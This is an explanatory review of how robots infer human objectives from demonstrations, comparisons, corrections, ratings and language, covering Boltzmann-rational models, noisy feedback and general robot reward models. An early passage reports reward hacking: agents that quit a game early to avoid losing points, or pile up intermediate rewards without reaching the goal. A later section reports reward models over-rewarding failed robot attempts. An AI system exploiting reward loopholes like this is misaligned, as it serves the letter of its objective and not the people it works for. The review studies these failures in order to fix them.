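# Learning human objectives from feedback in robotics: the open challenges and the proposed remedies

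## How does a robot infer what a person wants from feedback?

A robot uses a person's demonstrations, comparisons, corrections or descriptions of its behaviour to estimate what that person wants. The objective takes the form of a reward function, which scores every way of doing a task by how well it serves what the person wants. The robot can then use its estimate of that function to search for the motion that scores best, even in situations where nobody has taught it what to do.

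Learning objectives from feedback grew out of inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward function and a machine finds high-scoring behaviour by trial and error. The inverse problem, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell addressed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), is to infer the reward function from observed behaviour.

### Why designers learn objectives instead of writing them

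It is difficult to write a reward function by hand for most everyday tasks, because success is hard to define and harder to measure. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues ask what a suitable reward function would be for a robot that helps people around the house, and leave the question open. In *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), Abbeel and Ng point out that a driver wants several things at once, and that it is difficult to specify exactly how to trade them off.

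Mistakes in a hand-written reward function matter because a learning system optimises the function as written and may exploit its loopholes, which researchers call reward hacking. Kaufmann and colleagues describe agents that quit a game early to avoid losing points, and others that piled up intermediate rewards without reaching the goal. A care robot with the same kind of flaw could injure somebody.

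Even a careful designer lacks information that only the user has. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) observe in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that the designer of a household robot may not know how a particular owner would like it to treat their belongings. Objectives also differ between users and can change from day to day.

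Instead of learning a reward function, a robot could copy the person's actions directly. It would then be learning a policy, a rule that picks an action in each state. The argument for learning the reward instead is that it carries over better to new situations. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a person who pushes a robot arm closer to one table. An arm that has learned "stay close to tables" will also move closer to the next table, but an arm that has only memorised the adjusted path will not.

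### The kinds of feedback

People can tell a robot about their objective in several ways. In a demonstration, the person shows the whole task, for instance by guiding the robot's arm by hand as it puts a plate in the dishwasher. A comparison takes less effort, since the robot wipes the table in two ways and the person only says which they preferred. In a correction, the person changes the motion while it is under way, for instance by pressing the arm down when it is carrying a full cup too high. In a takeover, or intervention, the person assumes control, perhaps to steer the arm around a vase with a joystick, and then hands it back. A rating scores what the robot has just done, such as three stars out of five for laying a table. People can also use language, including complaints and instructions such as "keep the knives away from the edge".

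None of these kinds of feedback is best in every respect. Demonstrations carry a lot of information, but they need a teacher who can do the task through the robot's body. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, notes that this is often unrealistic because teleoperation is difficult, robot arms have many joints, and people can only keep track of so much. Comparisons avoid this problem, but each answer carries very little information. Baraka, Idrees and colleagues, in *Human-Interactive Robot Learning* (2025), add that comparisons work badly when the options are about equally good or equally bad, as when the wearer of an exoskeleton has to choose between two uncomfortable gaits. Ratings are easy to give, but the same behaviour can get different ratings from different people, or from one person whose attention has drifted.

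### Scoring a trajectory

The mathematics starts with the trajectory, the sequence of states that a robot passes through while doing a task. A feature is a measurable aspect of a trajectory that the objective may weigh, such as the arm's distance from a laptop or the angle of a cup. Most of the work in this field assumes a linear reward:

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

Here ξ is the trajectory, φ(ξ) is the list of its feature values, and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The score is the sum of each feature multiplied by its weight. The designer chooses the features in advance. The person knows the weights but the robot does not, so learning the objective means estimating w. Losey and colleagues scale every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and subtract a penalty for the force that the person applies, since people generally prefer a robot that gets the task right without help. Newer systems often replace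 the weighted sum with a neural network, but the inference works the same way.

Take a robot arm that has to carry a mug across a desk, past an open laptop. Path A swings wide of the laptop. Path B is short and goes right over it. Two features describe the paths, clearance from the laptop and directness, and for simplicity A scores 1 on clearance and 0 on directness, while B scores 0 and 1. The robot considers two hypotheses about the person:

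- Hypothesis 1, the laptop matters. The weights are (1, 0), so A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0.
- Hypothesis 2, the short way matters. The weights are (0, 1), so A has a reward of 0 and B a reward of 1.

The robot shows both paths and the person picks A. How far should that move the robot towards hypothesis 1?

### From a choice to a belief

To infer what a person wants from feedback, a robot needs a human model, which is an assumption about how a person with a given objective would produce feedback. A single answer would be conclusive only if people always chose the best option. People sometimes press the wrong button or misjudge a distance, so a robot that treats every answer as proof will eventually become certain of something false.

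The standard remedy is the Boltzmann-rational model, in which better options are exponentially more likely:

P(c | w) = exp(β · R(c)) / Σ exp(β · R(c′))

The left-hand side is the probability that a person with weights w chooses option c. The sum runs over the choice set, which is every option c′ the person could have chosen. The rationality coefficient β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0, all options are equally likely, so the feedback carries no information about w. As β approaches infinity, the probability that the person picks the best option approaches 1.

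Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), used this form for single actions, with the exponent measuring the total reward a person could still collect after taking the action. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, based a probability model of imperfect behaviour on the principle of maximum entropy, which favours the distribution that assumes least beyond the evidence. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, derive the Boltzmann-rational model as a description of people who settle for good enough. If a person's choices fall short of the best available reward by a certain amount on average, the model is the maximum-entropy description of that person, and a larger shortfall corresponds to a lower β.

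Bayes' rule then turns the choice into a belief about the weights:

P(w | c) ∝ P(c | w) · P(w)

The robot starts with a prior P(w), multiplies it by the probability of the observed choice under each w, and rescales the result to sum to 1.

In the mug example, suppose the robot starts with a prior of 0.5 for each hypothesis, and β = 2. Under hypothesis 1, where the laptop matters, the person picks A with probability exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(0)) = 7.39 / 8.39, or 0.88. Under hypothesis 2, where the short way matters, that probability is 1 / 8.39, or 0.12. The equal priors cancel, so after the person picks A, the robot's belief in hypothesis 1 is 0.88 / (0.88 + 0.12) = 0.88.

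Now let β = 0.5. The same calculation gives 1.65 / 2.65, and the belief in hypothesis 1 rises only to 0.62.

The same choice makes the robot fairly confident if it assumes the person is more reliable (β = 2), but teaches it very little if it assumes they are less reliable (β = 0.5). Each choice of A multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1 by exp(β), so four choices of A at β = 0.5 have the same effect as one at β = 2. Designers usually fix β in advance, though a robot can also estimate it from the feedback.

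An exact answer is easy to compute with two paths and two hypotheses, but it is usually infeasible with demonstrations, because the sum in the denominator covers every trajectory the person might have shown and the weights can take any value. Ramachandran and Amir instead sampled reward functions in proportion to their probability, which requires only the ratio of two candidates' probabilities, not the full sum. Others approximate the sum or keep only the most likely w. The latter takes little computation but discards the information about how unsure the robot should be.

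### Feedback as a choice from a set of options

The formula fits comparisons naturally, because the robot shows the person both options. Its connection to a shove or a sentence is less obvious. Jeon and colleagues argue that these are choices too, an idea they call reward-rational choice. To interpret any kind of feedback, the designer has to specify the options the person was choosing from and the robot behaviour each option stands for. The second part, which they call the grounding, is necessary because the reward function scores trajectories and can't score a sentence directly.

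For example, a person who presses the off switch could have left it alone. Pressing it stands for a trajectory in which the robot stops where it is and stays there, and leaving it alone stands for the trajectory the robot was about to follow. The robot therefore treats the press as an ordinary comparison and learns that standing still is better than what it had planned. The same method gives the following interpretations.

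| Feedback | Options the person had | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The trajectories on show | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every trajectory the person could have shown | The trajectory itself |
| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The planned trajectory, bent smoothly through the point to which the push moves the arm |
| Approval or disapproval | Approve, disapprove | What the robot did, or what the person had expected of it |
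| Language | Every instruction that makes sense for the task | Any trajectory that fits the words, all equally likely |

A takeover fits as well, since the person could have let the robot carry on.

A robot can learn more from the same feedback by considering the options a person didn't choose. For example, a robot told "do not go into the water" could obey by never moving. But someone who wanted the robot to stay put would have said so, and a robot that considers alternative instructions can rule out that reading. A robot can also learn from evidence that nobody meant to communicate, such as shoes left in a neat row by the front door because somebody preferred them that way.

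Because every kind of feedback uses the same formula, a robot can combine them by multiplying the probabilities, with a separate β for each kind. It can also work out which kind to ask for next. When Jeon and colleagues tried this in simple test environments, demonstrations were most informative at first, when the robot knew little, and comparisons were better later, for fine-tuning. Losey reports in *Towards Robots that Learn from Humans* that his group takes a similar approach to demonstrations, corrections and preferences, treating each input as a comparison with the alternatives the person did not select. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) applies this idea to a reward model that the robot learns from scratch. The model is trained to score the person's input higher than modified versions of it.

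This inference can fail because the robot rarely sees the options the person was choosing from. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) describes a novice who uses a joystick to teach an assistive arm to carry coffee. The novice wants to keep the cup upright, but even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. Suppose the robot considers two objectives, keeping the cup upright and spilling the coffee, and assumes the person could have shown anything from a full cup to an empty one. Most of those alternatives spill less than the demonstration did, so for any β above zero, the robot infers that the person wanted to spill the coffee. If it had compared the demonstration only with clumsier ones, which spill even more, it would have inferred that the person wanted the cup upright.

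### What the inference takes for granted

Even a perfect model of the person would leave some ambiguity, because several objectives can explain the same behaviour. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate this with a small problem in which an expert keeps returning to one state. A high reward in that state would explain this, but so would a high reward in either of two other states it can lead to. The formula adds another ambiguity because β and the weights appear only as a product, so a careless person with strong preferences can make the same choices as a careful person with mild ones. This is one reason for the robot to assign probabilities to several objectives instead of committing to the best guess. The ambiguity gets worse when the robot doesn't know what errors the person tends to make, because it can mistake a bias for a preference.

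The remaining difficulty is the human model. Jeon and colleagues warn that if this model is wrong, the robot may infer a worse reward function than a designer could have written by hand. In the mug example, getting from "the person picked A" to "0.88 for hypothesis 1" requires all of the following to be true.

The inference works only if the person is about as reliable as the chosen β implies and their mistakes are random. Somebody who tends to favour the first path shown will pick A under either hypothesis if the robot shows A first, and no value of β describes that habit. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) argues more generally that if a model cannot explain what people do when the reward is known, nobody can use it to infer the correct reward from their behaviour.

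The robot has to know which options the person had. If the person could see a chair blocking path B, their choice of A is no evidence about the laptop, and the robot's belief should have stayed at 0.5. The robot's hypotheses also have to include the features the person cares about. The person may not care about the laptop or the length of the path, but want the mug kept away from papers that lie under path B. Both hypotheses are then false, but Bayes' rule still divides the belief between them.

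The formula assumes that the person's answer sincerely reports which path they like better. That may be false if they are exaggerating to get their own way, or choosing an example because it teaches a clear lesson. It also assumes that the person stays the same. Ramachandran and Amir explicitly require that the expert's way of acting not change with time or in response to earlier events. But people who spend weeks with a robot get used to it, and the robot's own behaviour may change what they want.

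## How can a robot learn from unreliable comparisons and ratings?

Random mistakes are the least harmful kind of error in a human model, because they tend to cancel out as answers accumulate. But the robot still needs to know how many mistakes to expect. Suppose the person in the mug example compares the two paths three times and answers A, A, B. One A cancels the B, so the three answers count as much as a single A. A robot that assumes β = 5 multiplies the odds in favour of hypothesis 1, that the laptop matters, by exp(5), or 148, and becomes 99.3% sure of it. If β is really 1, the odds should rise only by a factor of 2.7, and the robot should be only 73% sure.

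The mixed answers suggest that β = 5 is too high. People with β = 5 would give this sequence of answers only 0.3% of the time, compared with 9.8% for people with β = 1. A robot with a fixed β cannot use this evidence to correct it.

### Where random errors come from

Some questions are hard because the options are nearly equally good. The Boltzmann-rational model handles these near-ties well. At β = 2, it predicts that a person will pick the better path 88% of the time when the rewards differ by 1, as in the mug example, but only 55% of the time when they differ by 0.1.

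Slips are different, since a person can press the wrong button however obvious the answer is. According to the model, a person with β = 5 errs about once in 150 answers when the rewards differ by 1, and once in three million when they differ by 3. A robot that relies on this will take one slip on an obvious question as overwhelming evidence. Designers can prevent that by adding a lapse rate ε, the fraction of answers that are pure guesses:

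P(c) = (1 − ε) · P_Boltzmann(c) + ε / 2

At ε = 0.1, every answer has a probability of at least 5%, so no single answer can multiply the odds by more than 19.

Inattention makes a person's reliability vary within a session. Someone may answer ten questions carefully and then guess on the next ten. An average β gives the careful answers too little weight and the guesses too much.

Researchers often study such errors with simulated teachers, whose true objective they know. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) built several for *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from comparisons. Some choose according to the Boltzmann-rational model, some give the wrong answer at a fixed rate, and others skip a question or judge the options equal.

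When several people give feedback, they may differ in how reliable they are or in what they want. The answers A, A, B could come from three perfectly reliable people, two of whom care about the laptop while the third wants the short way. One objective with a low β would fit these answers but describe none of the three people.

Ratings have a further problem, because people use the scale differently. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, a method that learns from several kinds of feedback, represent this with cutpoints, the levels of quality at which a person moves up to the next rating:

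P(rating k) = F(ψₖ − R) − F(ψₖ₋₁ − R)

Here R is the trajectory's reward, ψₖ is the cutpoint between ratings k and k + 1, and F is the logistic function, F(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)). On a scale of poor, fair and good, a strict rater with cutpoints at 0.5 and 2 rates a trajectory with R = 1 as good 27% of the time, while a lenient rater with cutpoints at −1 and 0.5 rates it as good 62% of the time. If the robot assumes that both raters use the same cutpoints, it will wrongly attribute the lenient rater's higher ratings to a better trajectory.

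### Estimating how reliable a person is

Designers often leave β out of the formula, which sets it to 1, or they use one value for every kind of feedback. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether it is better to estimate β from data. Their method starts with a calibration phase, in which the person gives feedback about an objective the robot already knows.

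In the mug example, the robot could ask the person to judge paths only by their clearance from the laptop and show them 20 pairs of paths that differ as much as A and B do. If the person picks the better path 15 times, the best estimate of β is the value at which the Boltzmann-rational model gives a 75% chance of picking the better path, which is ln 3, or about 1.1. The robot has to estimate β separately for each kind of feedback, because a person who compares paths reliably may still be clumsy with a joystick.

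Ghosal and colleagues tried this with simulated people on small grids, where the objective depended on the colours of the squares. The robot estimated β from 20 pieces of calibration feedback, then inferred an unknown objective from five more. When the simulated people were very unreliable, it did much better than a robot with β fixed at 1, and about as well as one given the true β. Estimating β also improved learning in a study with real people, whose errors needn't follow the Boltzmann-rational model.

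Outside the laboratory, the robot rarely has a known objective to calibrate β on. It can instead estimate β and the objective together by averaging over the objectives the person might have, but this takes more feedback. For example, if the robot has only the answers A, A, B, the best-fitting β is zero, which describes a person who is guessing.

Without a good estimate of β, guessing too low is safer than guessing too high. Suppose the person cares about the laptop but says B by mistake. At β = 1, the true hypothesis gives that answer a probability of 27%. At β = 5, it gives 0.7%, so one error makes the robot nearly rule out the true hypothesis. Ghosal and colleagues prove that this probability falls at least exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also prove that if a person never makes mistakes, the true objective remains among the best-fitting ones however low the assumed β is.

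But with a low β, the robot needs many more answers to reach the same confidence, and the person giving them may get tired and make more mistakes.

### Choosing questions that are worth asking

A robot can also reduce errors by choosing its questions well. The usual criterion is information gain, which is how much the robot expects to learn about the objective from an answer. It equals the robot's uncertainty about the answer minus the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the robot knew the objective. Information gain is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

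The following questions show how this works in the mug example, with β = 2 and equal belief in the two hypotheses.

| Question | Picks the first path if the laptop matters | Picks the first path if the short way matters | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path A or path B | 88% | 12% | 0.47 bits |
| Two middling paths, the first with 0.2 more clearance and 0.2 less directness | 60% | 40% | 0.03 bits |
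| A short path clear of the laptop, or a long one over it | 88% | 88% | 0 bits |

In the first two rows, the robot cannot predict at all which path the person will pick. If it asked the question whose answer was hardest to predict, it would have no reason to prefer A and B to the middling paths. If it maximises information gain, it prefers A and B, because most of the uncertainty about the answer for the middling paths comes from the person's difficulty in choosing. The last question is easy to answer but useless, because both hypotheses predict the same answer.

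A robot that uses neural networks can't list all its hypotheses, so Mehta and Losey approximate them in *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* by training three reward networks on the same feedback. They then look for two trajectories on which each network is confident but the networks disagree. They report that asking about such pairs speeds up learning.

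Information gain depends on β too. For the choice between A and B, it is 0.94 bits at β = 5 but only 0.16 bits at β = 1. A robot with the wrong β therefore misjudges which question to ask and how to interpret the answer. Ghosal and colleagues found that a robot that overestimates people's skill at demonstrating will ask for demonstrations when comparisons would teach it more. Even when β is the same for both types of feedback, comparisons are more informative at low values and demonstrations at high ones. This undermines the common practice of starting with demonstrations and then fine-tuning with comparisons.

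The amount of feedback also matters. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how far each kind of feedback narrows down the objective when people make no mistakes. Demonstrations narrowed it most when there were only five pieces of feedback, because each one rules out many alternatives. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can rank any two trajectories, including ones that no good demonstrator would show. Larian, Lin and colleagues also prove that some ambiguity can remain after unlimited feedback in one environment, which is a reason to collect feedback on the same objective in several environments.

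### Filtering out suspect answers

Some answers will be wrong however well the robot chooses its questions. Filtering methods look for answers that conflict with the person's other answers. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) trains the reward model mainly on answers that roughly agree with its current predictions, and reverses the answers that contradict those predictions most strongly.

In a gentler version, the robot uses the lapse rate to give less weight to answers that are more likely to be guesses. Suppose 10% of answers are guesses, β = 5, and the robot is 99% sure that the laptop matters. If the person now picks B, there is a 77% chance that they were guessing, so the robot should mostly ignore the answer. If the robot had been undecided between the hypotheses, the chance would be only 10%.

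The main weakness of filtering is that the robot judges the person's answers by its own current belief. A filter therefore works best when the robot already knows most of what it needs, and helps little at the beginning. If early mistakes have led the robot to the wrong objective, a strict filter will remove the accurate answers that could have corrected it. It will also remove answers from raters who have changed their minds or are in the minority.

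### Does it help to combine kinds of feedback?

Another protection is to collect several kinds of feedback, in the hope that they don't all fail together. Baur and colleagues use comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, in which a person halts the robot. Their method, MAVRL, trains one neural network to estimate the reward of each action in each state and the uncertainty of that estimate. It uses a separate model of how people give each kind of feedback. In the model for stops, for example, a person becomes more likely to intervene as the robot's mistakes add up. Training adjusts the reward estimates to make all the feedback probable at once.

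Designers of earlier systems had to decide by hand whether, for example, one demonstration should count as much as 25 comparisons. In MAVRL, the human models determine this weighting. A wrong noise level will therefore give one kind of feedback too much influence, and Baur and colleagues tested the effect. In one test, they generated nearly random comparisons (β = 0.01) while the model assumed β = 5. They corrupted the other kinds of feedback in similar ways.

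The table gives the results in two simulated grid worlds. A score of 100 means the learned reward produced behaviour as good as the true reward did, and 0 means the behaviour was no better than random.

| Corrupted feedback | Cliff grid, learning from this kind alone | Cliff grid, learning from all four | Sparse grid, learning from this kind alone | Sparse grid, learning from all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
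| Comparisons | 59 → 47 | 100 → 90 | 80 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| Demonstrations | 80 → 15 | 100 → 38 | 95 → 10 | 100 → 50 |
| Ratings | 41 → 30 | 100 → 100 | 59 → 30 | 100 → 100 |
| Stops | 84 → 29 | 100 → 100 | 90 → 20 | 100 → 90 |
| All four kinds | | 100 → 43 | | 100 → 50 |

The combination worked well despite bad comparisons, ratings or stops, but not when demonstrations were bad. The grid worlds used only one demonstration, so one erratic example was enough to cause the problem. This is probably because the human model multiplies the probabilities of every action in a demonstration. If the robot assumes the demonstrator is skilled, it treats an erratic path as a long series of deliberate choices.

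These results overstate the benefit of variety, because the combined learner also had more feedback in total. Baur and colleagues ran a separate test with uncorrupted feedback in which every combination got the same total amount, and the advantage of using all four kinds mostly disappeared on the grids. With 64 pieces of feedback in the sparse grid, all four kinds together scored 53, while comparisons alone scored 70. The best result, 88, came from combining demonstrations and ratings. Combinations did better on the continuous control tasks, where they generally matched or beat the best single kind. All the feedback was simulated, and even the corrupted feedback mostly followed the right formulas with the wrong settings. Real people may err in ways that none of the formulas describe.

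Mehta and Losey found a clearer benefit from mixing kinds of feedback when the total amount was fixed. In their simulation, 15 artificial teachers each gave a robot arm six pieces of feedback on how to carry a cup, either close to a table or clear of a laptop. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best possible trajectory and the robot's. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two comparisons led to lower regret than six pieces of any one kind or three each of any two kinds.

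They then ran a user study with 15 people, each of whom taught one of three tasks with four learning algorithms. On the task of keeping the arm away from the person, the unified learner had lower regret than all three alternatives. On the other two tasks (moving a cup near the table, and scooping and pouring), it clearly beat only two of them. Participants rated it the best learner, but they didn't find it easier to teach. Faster training may also have influenced their opinions, since a session took about 10 minutes with the unified learner and more than 15 with two of the others.

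The user study is stronger evidence for the unified algorithm than for mixing kinds of feedback. The algorithms differed in both how they learned and what feedback they used, and no group taught the unified algorithm with only one kind of feedback. The evidence that variety itself helps therefore comes from the simulation.

### Reward models trained on many robots

The methods above learn each new objective largely from scratch. Other researchers train one general reward model on a very large collection of robot videos. The model takes a video and an instruction, such as "fold the towel", and scores how well the robot is doing at each moment. Engineers can use these scores to train a robot on tasks that nobody has given feedback on.

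Most such models learn from progress labels, which rise steadily from close to 0 at the first frame of a successful demonstration to 1 at the last. This doesn't work for failed attempts, because a robot that picks up a towel, drops it and picks it up again doesn't make steady progress. *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds comparisons, which require knowing only which of two trajectories is better. Its model learned from over a million trajectories by 21 kinds of robot, as well as from videos of people.

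A computer generates the comparisons in three ways:

- It pairs a successful attempt with a failed or less complete attempt at the same task, and marks the more successful one as better.
- It pairs videos of two different tasks and gives the instruction for one of them. The video that matches the instruction wins.
- It plays part of a successful video backwards, so that the robot seems to undo its work. The original wins.

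Robometer then learns to predict the winner while also learning from the progress labels. Since no person answers any questions, there are no errors from slips or inattention. But the rules can introduce other errors, because they always rank a clumsy success above a careful attempt that narrowly fails, even if a user would prefer the careful attempt.

Liang and colleagues measured what each component contributed. The ranking scores below measure how closely the model's ordering of failed, mediocre and successful attempts matches the correct one. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. The last column shows how steadily the predicted reward rises during successful videos.

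| Training | Ranking in simulation | Ranking in new scenes | Steady rise in new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.63 | 0.31 | 0.93 |
| Progress labels and comparisons | 0.74 | 0.54 | 0.95 |
| Both, with failed attempts added | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.94 |

The last column barely changes, although the ranking score in new scenes doubles. A reward model can therefore track the progress of successful attempts almost perfectly and still be poor at distinguishing them from failures.

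Better ranking also led to better robot performance. Before practice, π₀, a vision-language-action model that turns camera images and an instruction into robot actions, succeeded at a simple task 20% of the time. After at most 45 minutes of practice with Robometer's rewards, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 55% for practice with RoboReward, another general reward model. RoboReward often gave its maximum score when the robot picked up the wrong object, so training reinforced the mistake. Each success rate comes from 20 trials.

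### Do reward models need to see bad behaviour?

RoboReward's mistake is an example of over-rewarding, in which a model gives a high score to behaviour that people would reject. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, argue that this is a systematic problem caused by the training data. Robots break things when they fail, so laboratories avoid collecting failures and often discard those they record. Because the training data is mostly successes, the models learn to reward signs that usually accompany success, such as a hand moving towards its goal, even when the robot knocks something over on the way.

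To test this, Tian and colleagues compared three reward models with human evaluators who had scored real robot attempts from 0 to 100. They counted how often a model and an evaluator agreed on which of two attempts was better. The models agreed with the evaluators 72–77% of the time on picking up and placing objects, and 52–62% of the time on tool-use tasks, where guessing would give 50%.

These figures show that the models disagree with human raters, but not that they over-reward, because a model can also rank two attempts wrongly by scoring the good one too low. The direct evidence for over-rewarding comes from a few videos. In one, a robot has to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hits the bowl, but all three models' scores keep rising. Near-ties may also contribute to the fall in agreement on harder tasks. The measure gives a pair with human scores of 60 and 61 the same weight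 as a pair with scores of 0 and 100, so if harder tasks produce more near-ties, agreement will fall even if the models are no worse at spotting serious failures.

Tian and colleagues then gave examples of failure to one of the models, GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model (here, GPT-5). Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of the failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, but didn't help with tool use. Adding moment-by-moment scores for a failed attempt improved accuracy by about 10%, even on tool use and pouring.

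The scores in that last condition came from GVL itself. The researchers had it score the same pair of attempts ten times and kept a set of scores that agreed with the human evaluator about which attempt was better. The improvement therefore depended on human judgement as well as on failure videos. All three conditions included failure videos, so the experiment can't rule out that videos of good behaviour with equally detailed scores would have helped too.

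Robometer provides stronger evidence. Liang and colleagues trained versions of it with and without failed attempts, and adding the failures improved the ranking both in simulation and in new scenes. In simulation, adding them also roughly doubled the training data, so some of the gain there may come from having more data. In the new scenes, training the model to compare attempts, without any real failures, had raised the score by more than adding the failures did.

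Although vision-language models may have already seen plenty of accidents on the internet, Tian and colleagues argue that those videos rarely show robots and don't come with human judgements of how bad each mistake was. Written descriptions of what can go wrong didn't help GVL recognise mistakes on video, which supports their argument.

Another objection is that cameras miss important information, such as how hard a gripper is squeezing. Tian and colleagues answer that people can judge these attempts without feeling the forces. That is a good reply for visible failures, such as a spilled cup, but less so for damage that can't be seen until later. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that Robometer may fail to detect a weak grasp until its effects become visible.

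A third proposal is to make reward models estimate their uncertainty, so that robots can be cautious without anyone collecting dangerous failures. But a model's rate of false approval depends on how it scores bad behaviour, which is almost impossible to measure from successful examples alone. Engineers could also write explicit rules, such as "the lid must never touch the bowl", and check them automatically. Such rules catch failures that somebody has anticipated, but it is hard to write enough of them for an ordinary kitchen.

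## How should a robot learn from imperfect physical corrections and takeovers?

Corrections and takeovers happen while the robot is still moving, so unlike comparisons and ratings, which come after a motion is finished, they can help the robot improve the rest of the same task. They are also clumsier: a person who presses an arm down to lower a mug may tilt the mug as well, and an operator who takes control of a humanoid robot may fumble at first. The robot has to work out which parts of the movement the person meant.

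### From a push to new weights

Most robot arms treat a push as a disturbance. They use impedance control, which makes the arm behave like a spring. It gives way when somebody pushes it and returns to its planned path when they let go. Losey and colleagues keep the spring, but they also use the push as evidence that the plan was wrong. Their robot repeats four steps as it works:

1. It bends the planned trajectory in the direction of the push. The start and end stay where they were, and the points near the person's hand move together so that the path remains smooth. The result stands for the trajectory the person would have preferred.
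2. It measures the features of the planned trajectory and the corrected one.
3. It updates the weights: w_new = w + α(φ(corrected) − φ(planned)).
4. It plans a new trajectory with the new weights.

If the corrected trajectory has more of some feature than the planned one, the weight on that feature goes up. The learning rate α determines by how much.

This rule follows from the Boltzmann-rational model with two additions. The person prefers small changes, because pushing takes effort, and the robot has a prior centred on its initial weights w₀. The robot cannot sum over every possible correction while it is moving, so Losey and colleagues approximate the sum. After one push, the most probable weights are then the ones that maximise

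w · (φ(corrected) − φ(planned)) − ‖w − w₀‖² / 2α

The first term favours weights under which the correction is a large improvement. The second penalises weights far from the starting point. The maximum is exactly the update in step 3, and α is the variance of the prior, so a large α suits a robot whose initial weights may be badly wrong.

In a simulation small enough for the robot to keep a probability for each hypothesis, doing so gave a regret of 0.55. The fast rule, which approximates the sum and keeps only the best guess, did slightly worse at 0.62. Another simulation tested whether the robot needs to learn weights at all or could simply follow the bent trajectory. A robot that learned weights avoided a laptop after four corrections, while one that only bent its path needed more because each push changed the path only locally.

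Ten people then compared the learning robot with an ordinary impedance-controlled one. They had to keep a cup upright, carry it lower, or steer it around a laptop. They used less force for less time with the learning robot, and the cup's motion was closer to the goal. They rated the learning robot 5.1 on a seven-point scale for understanding what they wanted, and the ordinary robot 1.7, but they didn't find the learning robot more predictable. Losey and colleagues chose the objectives and showed participants the desired path beforehand, so the study tested how well people can convey a given objective, which is easier than conveying a vague preference of their own.

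### Which changes did the person mean?

Each of those tasks had only one weight to learn. With more weights, a clumsy push is harder to interpret. Suppose a robot's objective has two features, a mug's height above the table and its distance from the person, and both weights start at 0. The person wants the mug lower. Their push reduces the height by 0.3 but accidentally reduces the distance by 0.1 too. With α = 1, the weight on height becomes −0.3 and the weight on distance −0.1. The robot now carries the mug lower, as intended, but also closer to the person, who has to push it away again.

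Losey and colleagues therefore propose updating one feature at a time. The robot assumes that the person meant to change a single feature, and picks the one that changed most. Here height changed most, so its weight still falls to −0.3, while the weight on distance stays at 0. Designers have to scale the features so their changes are comparable, or the robot would always pick a feature with a wide range. The rule also doesn't account for side effects. A lower path may be longer, for example, so even a perfect correction can change two features.

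Losey and colleagues first compared the rules using a simulated person who wanted a cup carried closer to the table. When the person guided the robot perfectly, both rules worked equally well. When the person's pushes were noisy and tended to pull the cup towards their own body, they had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps if it updated every weight, but 3.56 if it updated one at a time. The bias matters because purely random errors would tend to cancel out.

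The results with real people were less clear. Twelve people taught a robot arm two tasks. When both the cup's angle and its height were wrong, updating one feature at a time produced more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, it protected the cup's angle but left the robot further from the correct height. Accidental tilts may explain the height error, since the rule ignores height whenever a push changes the angle more. On both tasks, the rule led to fewer updates in the wrong direction, and participants reported less need to undo mistakes. But their corrections didn't take significantly less time or force.

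The rule loses information when a person intends one push to change two things. If they lower the mug by 0.3 and deliberately move it 0.2 further away, the robot ignores the change in distance. The person can still convey that change by pushing more, because the robot chooses a feature again at every timestep, and distance will change most once the height is nearly right. But a short task may end before then.

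Losey and colleagues did not measure this loss separately. The good results on the two-feature task don't show that it is small, because the participants knew which rule the robot was using and could have corrected the angle and the height one at a time.

### Learning as a dynamical system

Updating one feature at a time is one way to make learning less sensitive to clumsy input. Losey describes a more general approach from control theory, which studies whether a system, such as a heated room, will settle at its target despite disturbances. Losey applies this analysis to learning by treating the robot's current parameters as the system's state and the person's feedback as its input. The learning rule determines how the state changes. The aim is to design a rule that brings the parameters closer to the correct ones for a wide range of noisy inputs.

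Let θ be the robot's parameters, θ* the correct ones, and e = θ − θ* the error. In Losey's version, θ contains the weights of a neural network that chooses the robot's actions, so the robot learns a policy and infers no objective. It learns by gradient descent on a loss L, which measures how badly the current parameters fit the person's feedback. Each update changes the error to

e′ = e − α∇L(θ)

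The squared length of the new error is ‖e‖² − 2α e · ∇L(θ) + α²‖∇L(θ)‖². This is smaller than the old one if

α‖∇L(θ)‖² − 2e · ∇L(θ) < 0

This is Losey's sufficient condition for convergence. The product e · ∇L(θ) measures how well the update points towards the correct parameters, while the first term grows with the step size and represents the risk of overshooting.

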